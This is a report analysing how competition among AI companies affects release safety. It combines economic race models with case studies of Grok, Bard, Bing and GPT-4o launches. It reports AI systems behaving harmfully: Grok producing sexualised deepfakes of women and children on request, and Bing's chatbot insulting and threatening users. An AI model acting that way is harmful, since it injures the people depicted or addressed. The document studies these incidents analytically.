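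In the launch condition, a technical gamble changes B, the profit the firm might make. A release becomes more dangerous only if q, the chance of a serious failure, rises or the failure would do more damage. A gamble therefore makes a release more dangerous when whatever improves the firm's chance of catching up also puts other people at risk.

Skipping tests is one such case, because it saves time. Suppose the follower in the chatbot contest would earn 20 by winning and nothing by losing, and can widen its spread from 5 to 20 only by rushing its release. Rushing then raises its expected profit by 5.7. If a failure would cost it 8, like the entrant in the report's first worked example, it would accept up to a 71% chance of one. If a failure would cost it 70, like the incumbent in that example, it would accept up to 8%. Being behind gives the firm a reason to rush, but the risk it will accept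 depends more on how much it has to lose.

A follower that can't match the leader's quality may also attract users by loosening the limits on its product, so that it answers requests the leader refuses. Some of those requests are harmless, and refusing them only annoys people. Others are requests to harm someone, and the willingness to answer them that attracts users also makes the product dangerous.

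But Cabral's model predicts only that a laggard will want to differ from the leader. If the leader is careless, the laggard could differ by being careful.

### xAI and Grok

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 and released its chatbot, Grok, that November, a year after ChatGPT. The company advertised from the start that Grok would answer questions most other chatbots rejected. It also published safety information late. It launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, a day after an earlier version had posted antisemitic messages on X, Musk's social network. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the omission, and xAI published the card about six weeks later. Google, an incumbent, had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that spring about three weeks before publishing its model card.

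The more serious failure came from a feature that people wanted. Grok's "Spicy Mode" let users make sexualised deepfakes of women and children with simple prompts, according to Free Malaysia Today's *California begins probe of Musk's Grok over sexualised AI images* (2026). In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. It also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. None of the three annual risk reports that X had sent the EU mentioned Grok.

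*The Grok Nudify Controversy*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes how Grok began telling users on 9 January that only paying subscribers could generate images, though people could still use it to undress women. Indonesia and Malaysia then became the first countries to block Grok. Britain's media regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and California opened one two days later. By then X had promised to stop Grok generating sexualised images of women and children, and the European Commission said it would assess the changes, according to DW. Malaysia restored access on 23 January because X had added safety measures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026).

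Formal penalties have been much slower. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October, when the British regulator narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. Vergnolle wrote that the EU's investigation of Grok was also unresolved in early December, when a new EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. Cook and Chan's *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) reported that the EU had fined X €120 million in late 2025 for breaches unrelated to Grok, including its deceptive blue checkmarks, and that the US government has since backed X's attempt to overturn the fine. International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found such images still on Grok in June.

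A block immediately takes away B in the country that imposes it, whereas a fine may arrive years later or never. This may explain why xAI made concessions within days of the first blocks. But several governments were threatening action at the same time, so it is hard to attribute the concessions to the blocks alone. It is also unclear how many users left, since the people making the images were getting what they asked for.

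Vergnolle argues that xAI removed Grok's guardrails or never built them "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value." That fits the theory of a latecomer trying to stand out, and outside raters have also graded xAI's safety practices poorly. But xAI was far from desperate. It announced a $20 billion funding round on 6 January, during the scandal, and Grok 4 had scored at or near the top of several public tests when it was released. xAI lagged more in users than in technology. Musk had also complained about overcautious chatbots before xAI had released one, so Grok might have had loose limits even if xAI had been first.

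### Caution as a selling point

Anthropic was a late entrant too. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it released its first public chatbot in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT. It had trained the first version of its model, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. From the beginning, Anthropic presented itself as the company that took safety most seriously. It published a safety framework in September 2023, though it later changed its commitment to pause development.

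This strategy makes commercial sense if the customers are businesses such as banks, which have their own reasons to want a careful supplier and may pay extra for one. Shapiro's newcomers had to sell at a loss until buyers recognised their quality, and Anthropic had investors willing to fund such losses. Grok's users on X included people who preferred a product with fewer limits. The difference between Anthropic and xAI may therefore have more to do with their customers than with when they entered the market.

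We don't know how many of Anthropic's customers chose it for its caution, since many may have just liked Claude's performance. Anthropic was also never far behind in capability. It had a working chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its decision to hold the chatbot back doesn't contradict the prediction that firms far behind will gamble. But the decision does show that a late entrant with no existing profits to protect can still withhold a product.

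### Why a careless leader may do more harm

Even if followers are more careless, the leader may be more dangerous, because it is the first to build a model that can do serious damage. In 2025, several companies couldn't rule out that their new models would help novices make biological weapons, because those models were so capable. A follower with a weaker model and no safeguards might have posed less of a threat.

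Fudenberg and Koh (2026) built this idea into a two-firm model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. A safety threshold, representing the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a steady rate. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits depends only on how far the more capable firm is above that threshold. In what they call the pacing equilibrium, the leader goes a chosen distance past the threshold and pauses, while the follower develops as fast as it can. The follower adds no risk until it overtakes the leader, even though its pace looks reckless.

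In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for companies to slow the most advanced development so that safety work could catch up. Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, was among those who supported the idea. A slowdown could reduce the danger, but it would also give a firm in xAI's position time to catch up with the leaders, so Musk's support is only weak evidence of how careful xAI would be.

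The assumption that only the most capable firm creates risk is questionable once both firms have dangerous models. Suppose the leader's model has a 2% chance of causing 10,000 units of harm, while the follower's weaker model has a 20% chance of causing 100. The expected harm is 200 from the leader and 20 from the follower. If the follower builds an equally capable model a year later and is still as careless, its expected harm rises to 2,000. It would match the leader's 200 only if better defences, such as vaccines or repaired software, had by then cut the possible damage by 90%. A two-year lag might leave enough time to prepare those defences, but a three-month lag probably wouldn't.

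## Economic models of launching before a rival

A firm that delays its product for testing gives rivals time to launch first. In the launch condition, F is what the firm loses if a rival does so. The earlier examples assumed values for F, but several recent economic models derive it from market conditions and show when it leads firms to launch too early.

### What a firm loses by going second

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) traces the advantage of launching first to several sources, including user data. A company can use people's questions and corrections to find where its model goes wrong and train a better one, which attracts more users. This data helps most with unusual requests, which are hard to collect in advance. But the paper also cites work by Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, who argue that the advantage is weaker if rivals can get similar data or if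 extra data soon stops helping.

Switching costs also give an advantage to the firm that launches first. An assistant that has learned someone's preferences, or that an office has built into its routines, is a nuisance to replace. These costs will probably grow as people hand over more of their work to AI.

AI also speeds up research on AI, so the company with the best model can use it to build the next one faster. This gives companies a strong reason to be ahead in development but a weaker reason to release early, because they can use a model internally without selling it. Release helps mainly by bringing in money for more computing power.

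The efficiency effect gives an incumbent a reason to protect its existing profits, whereas these advantages give any firm a reason to launch first, even one with no profits yet. Their size is hard to estimate. OpenAI's dominant share of the US chatbot market suggests that launching first can be very valuable, though some of its users may have just preferred the product.

### Launch now or test first

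Choi and colleagues' model has two identical firms and two periods. In the first period, each firm either launches its product or holds it back to test it. If a firm launches, everyone finds out whether the product is safe. An unsafe product does serious harm, and the firm withdraws it. Testing harms nobody but may fail to detect that a product is unsafe. A firm that waited can launch in the second period, when it knows its own test result and, if its rival launched, whether the rival's product was safe.

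In an economic model of two competing AI firms, each firm pays for only part of the harm it causes. The two products' risks are correlated because AI companies build their systems in similar ways. If both products are safe but one firm launched earlier, that firm keeps more than half of the market in the second period.

The following example applies Choi and colleagues' formulas to hypothetical figures. A safe product earns a firm with the market to itself $1 billion per period, and an unsafe one costs it $1 billion in damages. Each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and if one is unsafe, there is a 91% chance that the other is too. Tests make no errors, and the two periods count equally.

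A firm that launches alone in the first period expects a profit of $450 million and damages of $550 million, so it loses $100 million on average. There is also a 40% chance that both products are safe, in which case launching early gives the firm an advantage later. If it keeps 80% of the market instead of half, this advantage, F, is worth 40% × 30% × $1 billion, or $120 million. F exceeds the expected loss, so the firm launches instead of waiting.

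If the rival launches too, the firms share the first period's profits and damages, so each expects to lose only $50 million then. F is still $120 million, because a firm that did not launch would be left with 20% of the market. A rival's launch therefore makes launching more attractive.

| Market share the early launcher keeps | F, $ million | Gain from launching now if the rival waits, $ million | Gain from launching now if the rival launches, $ million | Outcome |
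|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 20 | 70 | Both launch |
| 70% | 80 | −20 | 30 | Both launch or both wait |
| 60% | 40 | −60 | −10 | Both wait |

In the top row, each firm launches regardless of what it expects the other to do. Each earns $200 million on average over the two periods, but would have earned $250 million if both had waited. The chance that at least one of them releases an unsafe product is 60%, compared with zero if both had tested first. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom.

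The middle row is the "fear of missing out" case. Each firm prefers to wait if the other waits and to launch if the other launches, so both waiting and both launching are stable outcomes. To prevent a race here, it might be enough for each firm to convince the other that it will wait. That wouldn't work in the top row, where a firm that believed such a promise would take advantage of it by launching.

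Correlated risks make a race more likely, because a head start is most valuable against a rival that will still be in the market later, and similar products tend to survive together. If the risks in this example were independent, the chance that both products were safe would fall from 40% to 20%, and F in the top row would fall from $120 million to $61 million. The race would then become a case of fear of missing out.

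The chances of harm in this example are unrealistically high because damages equal only one period's profit. If damages were nine times as large, an untested launch would lose money on average in the first period once the chance of harm passed 10%.

Choi and colleagues also calculated how much a firm with no competitors should pay in damages for its decisions to match society's interests. It should pay less than the full harm because it doesn't receive the full benefit of its product. If customers gain $2 for every $1 of the firm's profit, damages should be a third of the harm. With two firms, this level of liability aligns their combined interests with society's, but each may still launch early to get ahead of the other.

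### Learning from a rival's release

A firm may also wait so that its rival takes the risk of finding out whether the product is safe. Suppose the two products are so similar that both are safe or both are unsafe, and the chance that they are unsafe is 60%. Tests catch 80% of unsafe products, and a firm that launches first keeps 60% of the market.

A firm that launches alone then expects to earn $40 million over the two periods. Its rival expects $160 million, because it can watch what happens and enter only if the product turns out to be safe. If both wait and rely on their own tests, each expects $92 million. If both launch, each expects $100 million. They would be slightly better off launching together, but neither will launch, because waiting pays more whatever the other firm does.

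Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, which it is from the firms' point of view. It may not be insufficient for society, because waiting cuts the chance that either firm releases an unsafe product from 60% to about 22%. Choi and colleagues found that society does best when both firms wait, if the harm is large enough and the two periods matter about equally.

When damages equal one period's profit and both periods count equally, the result depends mainly on the chance that a product is unsafe:

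- Below 50%, an untested launch is profitable in itself, so even firms that coordinated would launch at once.
- Between 50% and 67%, firms may race if the first-mover advantage is large, or hold back too much if it is small. At a 55% chance of harm, the dividing line is a market share of about 61% for the early launcher. At 60%, it is 75%.
- Between 67% and 73%, no first-mover advantage is large enough to cause a race, but insufficient entry is still possible.
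- Above 73%, both firms wait, which is also what they would have agreed on.

These ranges show which problem can occur, but whether it does also depends on how accurate the tests are and how similar the products are. The ranges also leave out the fear-of-missing-out case, because Choi and colleagues assumed here that firms settle on whichever outcome is better for both. Allowing for that fear makes races much more common.

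ChatGPT's release could show Google mostly how the public would react to a chatbot's mistakes. A release is less informative about rare or delayed harms. The model assumes that one period on the market reveals whether a product is safe, so it probably overstates how much firms can learn by watching a rival's release.

Choi and colleagues' economic model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product. A firm can withdraw an app, but not model weights that people have already downloaded. This complicates their suggestion that governments should support open models to reduce the advantage of going first.

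### Speed, safety and the number of firms

In Choi and colleagues' model, firms choose when to launch but not how much to spend on safety. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows a firm down, which lowers its chance of being first. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe.

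They also found a critical market size below which a firm can expect to benefit from achieving AGI. In larger markets, firms still race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

A firm may launch an AI system at an expected loss if it would expect to lose more by letting a rival win. Suppose the first firm to build AGI gains 100 if there is no catastrophe, every firm loses 200 if there is one, and the chance of catastrophe is 40% whichever firm wins. The winner expects 60 − 80 = −20, while a loser expects −80 because it faces the same danger without the prize. Each firm would therefore rather win than lose, although all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which competition makes firms deploy at an expected loss, but argues that well-designed liability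 could still deter unsafe releases.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives depends on which side of the critical market size the market falls. Wealth therefore doesn't make firms safer in general, even before we consider how much each could pay in damages.

### How much of the speed comes from the contest

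Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled a race between three identical labs. The model starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs take 18 months to reach that end point, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

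Gan's explanation turns on how much a lab demands in return for a month's delay. Delay gives safety research time to catch up, which lowers the cumulative hazard, a measure of the total danger over the period. Under the common rule, the labs accept another month if it lowers this measure by at least 0.0025, which covers the cost of receiving their profits a month later. A racing lab demands more for two reasons:

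- It counts only its own third of the danger that the three labs create, which raises the figure to 0.0075.
- Arriving a month later also reduces its chance of winning the commercial prize, which adds another 0.075.

The total is about 33 times what the labs would demand if they acted together. The contest doesn't have to be all-or-nothing to have this effect. In Gan's model, a lab a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third when all three are level.

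The contest and each lab's failure to count all of the danger from its own research multiply each other's effect, so whichever we remove first accounts for most of the extra risk. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the way to the common rule's 6%. If we first made each lab count all of the danger from its own research, the risk would fall from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest after that would close only 39% of the original gap.

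| Share of the extra risk due to the contest | Risk of 75% at full speed | Risk of 25% at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

Gan's model also partly assumes that the contest is important. Gan chose the contest's strength so that the labs would put half their computing power into research, and took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no contest of this kind makes labs race at the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers have given median estimates of 5 to 10%, although those don't assume a race at full speed. The figures of 18 and 69 months are therefore better read as an illustration of how much private and joint interests can differ than as a forecast.

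In this model, a careful lab can do fairly little alone. If one of the three labs adopted the common rule's pace, the other two would cut the share of their computing power used for research from 50% to 35%. The overall risk would fall to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three labs.

In Gan's model, labs also respond to the lower danger from more safety work by speeding up, which offsets part of the benefit. Requiring every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5% reduced the risk only from 75% to 54%. This is a reason to doubt that agreements such as the White House Accord, which covers safety audits but not speed, would slow a race.

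### When firms can slow down together

In Gan's model, labs choose a pace once and keep to it, so they can't punish a rival that speeds up. Fudenberg and Koh assume instead that each of two firms can see what the other is doing and change speed at any time. The firms can then keep capabilities advancing only as fast as safety does, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, without outside enforcement. Whether this happens depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead.

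The condition is simplest when the danger is the same however far capabilities are ahead of safety. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Two firms that slow down together each give up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α, because its rival pulls ahead. These two amounts are the boundaries between three kinds of outcome.

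If g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. When the hazard rate of disaster is below 0.5, the firms race because the danger is too small to justify even joint restraint. Above 1, a leader would slow down for its own sake even if its rival kept racing, so racing can't be permanent. Between 0.5 and 1, either pacing or racing can last, much as in the fear-of-missing-out case. Both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples in this range, a leader that slows down against a rival determined to race is about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced too.

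Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because a firm that moves only as fast as safety research then gives up less growth. If g were 0.9, the boundaries would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Restraint is also easier for patient firms, because a race becomes more dangerous the longer it goes on. A start-up that may run out of money within a year has less reason to care about that later danger.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If companies keep new models hidden for six months and safety advances at half of top speed, a firm that secretly races gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. In the middle range, firms therefore keep pacing themselves only if the delay before a rival notices is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who can see unreleased models, such as the non-profit METR, could shorten this delay.

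In both this model and Choi and colleagues' model, firms go ahead when the danger is low and hold back when it is severe. When the danger is moderate, they may race even though both would be better off holding back. But whether firms hold back from severe danger depends on their knowing how severe it is and losing a great deal themselves if things go wrong. A company that underestimates a severe danger will behave as if it were moderate, and so may race.

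### When competition makes a product safer

Tsoy modelled competition among an AI provider's business customers and reached a more reassuring result. In the model, the provider decides how much safety training to do, then bargains with each customer over fees. The customers can add their own safety training before they compete with one another.

The provider invests more in safety when it has more business customers, because it pays for the training once and every customer benefits. Suppose the provider's general training carries over to customers' tasks with an exponent of one half, so that four times the data is twice as useful. If the provider charges subscription fees and customers still add some training of their own, doubling the number of customers then quadruples the safety data the provider collects.

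But stronger competition among those customers doesn't always help. If their products become more alike, their profits shrink, and a provider that charges by usage then invests less.

Unlike the other models, Tsoy's assumes that the businesses paying for the AI also pay for its accidents. If bad advice from a chatbot costs each of ten travel agencies $1 million, preventing it is worth $10 million to them, and the provider can charge for some of that. Preventing the same chatbot from helping someone make a weapon would be worth very little to a travel agency, and the model doesn't cover harm of this kind.

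In Tsoy's model, a provider loses nothing by taking longer over safety training, whereas in the other models the time spent on safety lets a rival get ahead. Tsoy also sketched a version with several providers and, again, no first-mover advantage. In that version, competition lowers providers' fees but leaves their safety investment unchanged. This suggests that competition between AI companies becomes dangerous when launching early is profitable and someone else bears the harm, but is not dangerous in itself.

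### What changes when firms are unequal

The models explain fairly well when rivalry raises risk, but they explain much less about which firm takes the risk. The firms in Choi and colleagues' model are identical, as are the labs in Gan's. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can differ in capability but earn profits in the same way. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that real AI companies differ in how they approach safety. Their example with perfect tests is simple enough that one could change one firm at a time and see how the outcome changes.

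In the middle row of the table, an early launcher keeps 70% of the market and both firms could be content to wait. If one of them were an entrant that could pay only $900 million in damages instead of $1 billion, launching first would gain it $35 million instead of losing it $20 million. It would then launch whatever it expected its rival to do, and the rival, knowing this, would gain $30 million by launching as well. A small difference in assets would therefore make a race certain when both firms might otherwise have waited, and the richer firm would also ship an untested product.

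If a failure would also cost the richer firm $500 million in lost reputation, the firm would lose about $107 million by joining the race, so it would wait and test while the entrant launched alone. It would join only if a failure would cost it less than about $1.11 billion in total. Incumbents are therefore likely to follow their challengers unless they have far more to lose.

Existing profits make an incumbent less likely to start a race, but they don't stop it from joining one. In the top row, where an early launcher keeps 80%, suppose the incumbent earns $50 million per period from an old product that any new launch would displace. If it launches before a rival that waits, it loses $30 million, whereas without the old product it would gain $20 million. If the rival launches, the old profit is gone whatever the incumbent does, and launching too still gains it $70 million. An entrant with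 no old product would launch either way.

The first-mover advantage may also differ between the firms. A company that already reaches most internet users through its other products might be able to launch second and still win half of the market. F would then be zero for that company, and in every row of the table it would do better to wait, even if its rival launched. An entrant without such reach may get only one chance to win users before the incumbent arrives, which gives it a reason to hurry even if it has as much to lose from an accident as the incumbent does.

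## What AI firms did after a rival's launch

Race models predict that a rival's launch will lead some firms to release products they would otherwise have tested for longer. AI companies have launched competing products often enough since ChatGPT for us to look for this behaviour. The record isn't a fair sample, because journalists mostly investigate launches that went badly, so the table also includes a few cases in which a company didn't rush.

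The day counts run from the rival's launch to the responder's public release. A short gap doesn't prove that the launch caused the release, which the company may have scheduled before the launch.

| Rival's launch | Response | Responder's position | Days | Testing and review | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Nov 2022 | Google's Bard | Incumbent in search, entrant in chatbots | 111 | Faster reviews; two reviewers opposed release | Error in an advertisement; Alphabet lost $100 billion in value |
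| ChatGPT, Nov 2022 | Microsoft's Bing chatbot | Small competitor in search | 69 | OpenAI reportedly advised going slowly | Insults and threats; limits on conversations |
| ChatGPT, Nov 2022 | Anthropic's Claude | Entrant | 104 | Held back since 2022 | No comparable scandal |
| Claude 3, Mar 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4o | Incumbent in chatbots | 70 | About a week of catastrophic-risk tests, according to staff | Lawsuits, which OpenAI contests |
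| No single launch | Google's AI Overviews, May 2024 | Incumbent in search | – | A year of trials with volunteers | Absurd advice; rapid fixes |
| DeepSeek R1, Jan 2025 | OpenAI's o3-mini | Incumbent in chatbots | 11 | Release already planned | No known failure |
| No single launch | Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mar 2025 | Follower in chatbots | – | Model card 22 days late | Criticism |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mar 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | Incumbent in chatbots | 22 | Less than a week for some testers, according to press reports | No known failure from short tests |
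| Kimi K2, Jul 2025 | OpenAI's open-weight models | Incumbent in chatbots | 25 | Postponed for more tests | No known failure |
| Gemini 3, Nov 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 | Incumbent in chatbots | 23 | Some staff reportedly wanted more time | No known failure |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Feb 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | Incumbent in chatbots | 0 | Dispute over a missing safeguard | Criticism |

### Google's reviews after ChatGPT

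Google had kept its chatbots from the general public for years, but it changed its plans in nine days, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, then had to win over the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives known for their caution.

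Jen Gennai, whose team checked products against Google's AI principles, was recorded telling her staff that Walker had called the releases the company's priority at that meeting and asked the executives to get in line. Some of the executives said they would maintain their safety standards. The New York Times' *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution* drew on this recording and on interviews with 15 current and former employees of the two companies.

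Google also proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessment of products' possible harms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* reported that the company had moved people from several departments, including trust and safety, to work on new AI products.

Google didn't lower its standards equally for all products. The New York Times saw slides from January 2023 or earlier in which Google prioritized accuracy and safety in a planned demonstration of a search chatbot. For other products, it would try to limit hate speech, danger and misinformation rather than prevent them. This suggests that Google still worried most about its reputation in search, where it had the most to lose.

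Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) reports that Google scored products on their readiness for release in several categories. Products still had to score 100% on child safety, but Gennai suggested in December 2022 that 80 or 85% might be enough on "fairness", the company's term for reducing bias. Employees who tested Bard found that it gave dangerous advice on landing a plane and scuba diving. Nearly 7,000 people viewed one internal message asking Google not to launch it.

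In March 2023, two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended blocking Bard's release. Accounts differ on what happened to their evaluation. People familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, and that she had corrected mistakes in the document and listed more risks. She told Bloomberg that senior leaders then approved a limited launch with better guardrails and disclaimers. Google said that responsible AI remained a top priority, and some of its employees thought Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

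Fox Business later published a similar allegation by a former high-level employee in *How a 'code red' meeting and ChatGPT led execs to take 'shortcuts'*. This adds little evidence, since the source may be one of the people who had already spoken to other journalists. But Gennai herself confirms that her team raised concerns and that senior leaders went ahead anyway.

### The $100 billion mistake

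Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023, 68 days after ChatGPT's release, as a test of an "experimental" service, according to Fortune (2023). Bard made its most expensive mistake before the public could use it, when it said in an advertisement that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. A different telescope had taken that picture in 2004.

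Two days later, Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9%, and the company lost $100 billion in market value. Google said the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, and that it was starting such testing that week with outside testers. Coulter and Bensinger (2023), in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, quoted an analyst who blamed the mistake on Google's rush to catch up.

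Investors were reacting to signs that Google was behind as well as to the error, so rushing doesn't account for all of the $100 billion fall. Microsoft had presented its own chatbot the day before, and at an event on the morning of the fall, Google didn't explain when or how it would put Bard into search. In terms of the launch condition, the fall reflected some mixture of lost reputation (R), which is a reason to slow down, and ground lost to a rival (F), which is a reason to hurry. Google opened Bard to some users six weeks later.

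### What Google would have done anyway

Google would probably have released a chatbot eventually, and ChatGPT seems to have brought that release forward by months rather than years. The slides listed products Google expected to show at its conference in May 2023, including a third version of AI Test Kitchen. Pichai also recalled that a Google chatbot might have been only a few months away. This timing is uncertain because the council reviewed the plans after ChatGPT's launch, when they may already have changed.

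These reports suggest that Google changed course for both reasons considered earlier. The threat to its search profits explains the "code red", and employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders also thought the public might forgive a product's faults if the company called it an experiment.

Google remained partly cautious after OpenAI's success. It took longer than Microsoft to respond, started with a limited release and kept its strictest standard for child safety. It gave up its caution about inaccuracy and bias, which ChatGPT's users had shown they would tolerate. We can't infer from this that an incumbent would relax its standards on biological weapons because an entrant had done so.

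### Microsoft was already in a hurry

Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot 69 days after ChatGPT, but much of the hurry began before ChatGPT came out. Nadella decided in the summer of 2022 that OpenAI's technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. In October, Microsoft moved most members of one of its largest ethics teams to other groups. It laid off the rest in March 2023, although Natasha Crampton, who led responsible AI, said hundreds of employees still worked on ethics.

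Microsoft had also tested its chatbot on the public. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India seem to have used "Sydney", the chatbot's internal name, months before its official launch. According to Semafor, Microsoft didn't initially disclose the Indian tests or what it had learned from them.

Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarised an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India in 2022 without clearance from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. When a former OpenAI employee made a similar claim in 2024, Microsoft first denied it, then confirmed that small tests had used an early version of the model without the board's prior review. This is one of the better-documented safety shortcuts in chatbot development, and it can't have been a response to ChatGPT, which hadn't yet launched.

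OpenAI warned Microsoft not to rush GPT-4 into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that TechYes summarised. Within days of its launch in February 2023, Bing's chatbot insulted and threatened users and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him.

After the first week of testing, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or lead it to copy a user's tone. The company argued that it couldn't develop such a product "solely in the lab". That is true of some faults, but a few employees could have tested conversations of this length before the launch. Soon afterwards, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day. Only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so the company gave up little by setting these limits.

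Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, argued for speed in a March 2023 email. He thought the first company to introduce a product would win in the long term, and that it would be a fatal error to "worry about things that can be fixed later". Bing's chatbot launched six weeks before Google's Bard, yet Google kept its share of the search market. An executive who overestimates the advantage of launching first will rush even when launching second would do the company little harm.

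Microsoft rushed to put GPT-4 into Bing despite being wealthy and well known. It would probably have released the product in 2023 even without ChatGPT, though perhaps with less pressure to announce it before Google did.

### Google's later releases

Google launched AI Overviews, summaries that appear above its search results, to everyone in the United States on 14 May 2024. OpenAI had presented GPT-4o only the day before, too late to have prompted the launch. Google had been under broader pressure from chatbots and from AI search start-ups such as Perplexity.

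There is no good evidence that Google shortened its tests of AI Overviews. Volunteers had used an earlier version for a year. The summaries still included advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. Google said that it had tested the feature extensively, that some screenshots of bad answers were fake, and that many errors came from unusual questions. It made more than a dozen changes within about two weeks.

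The question about rocks shows why a long trial may not be enough. Few people ask how many rocks to eat, and one of the few pages that discussed it was a joke. Among the millions who used Google after the launch, some deliberately looked for such questions. An incumbent with a huge audience can discover on the first day serious faults that it had missed for a year, even if it hasn't skimped on testing.

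Google took a clearer shortcut with Gemini 2.5 Pro, though in documentation rather than testing. It released the model on 25 March 2025 and published the model card on 16 April. Google said the release was experimental and had already been tested for safety. If so, the delay didn't make the model more dangerous, but for three weeks outsiders couldn't check what Google had found. Google published late even though it was no longer an incumbent surprised by a start-up. By then it had a large audience and a model near the top of public rankings.

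### OpenAI, chasing and chased

OpenAI hurried to release ChatGPT before it had a market to defend. In mid-November 2022, its executives asked employees to release a chatbot within two weeks, according to a New York Times column that Khaleej Times republished. Some executives feared that a rival would release one before GPT-4 was ready. They also wanted feedback from users. OpenAI released ChatGPT 13 days later. The company declined to comment on the column.

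The ChatGPT launch was less reckless than it sounds, because ChatGPT ran on an improved version of an older model and OpenAI already had an unreleased chatbot to build on. OpenAI was much slower with GPT-4, the more capable model. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it under its own name in March 2023, after about seven months of testing and adjustments. During those months, OpenAI had a large technical lead over most competitors. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used GPT-4, reached the public five weeks before OpenAI's own release.

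In May 2024, OpenAI was the incumbent in chatbots, but its lead had shrunk. Anthropic's Claude 3 had overtaken GPT-4 on some tests in March, and Google was due to present new AI products on 14 May. OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before. Three people told The Washington Post that OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks in order to meet the launch date. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reported that the tests took one week. Before the tests began, the company had invited staff to a launch party.

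OpenAI agreed that the schedule was tight but denied cutting corners. A company representative said the team had practised the tests in advance and booked evaluators in several cities. According to the Washington Post text in Sun Journal, OpenAI would have launched an earlier, already tested version if the results had been alarming. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, acknowledged in Windows Central that the launch had been stressful. The two accounts differ mainly on whether a week was enough. OpenAI's system card, published that August, rated the model's risk as low or medium in every category, and the company's rules allowed release at those levels.

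Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that it had compressed GPT-4o's safety tests to launch before Google. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death. The compressed tests that staff described covered catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, so another month of them might not have revealed how the model would respond to a vulnerable teenager. A less hurried launch might also have left time for other tests, but that is harder to establish.

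### Short tests without a panic

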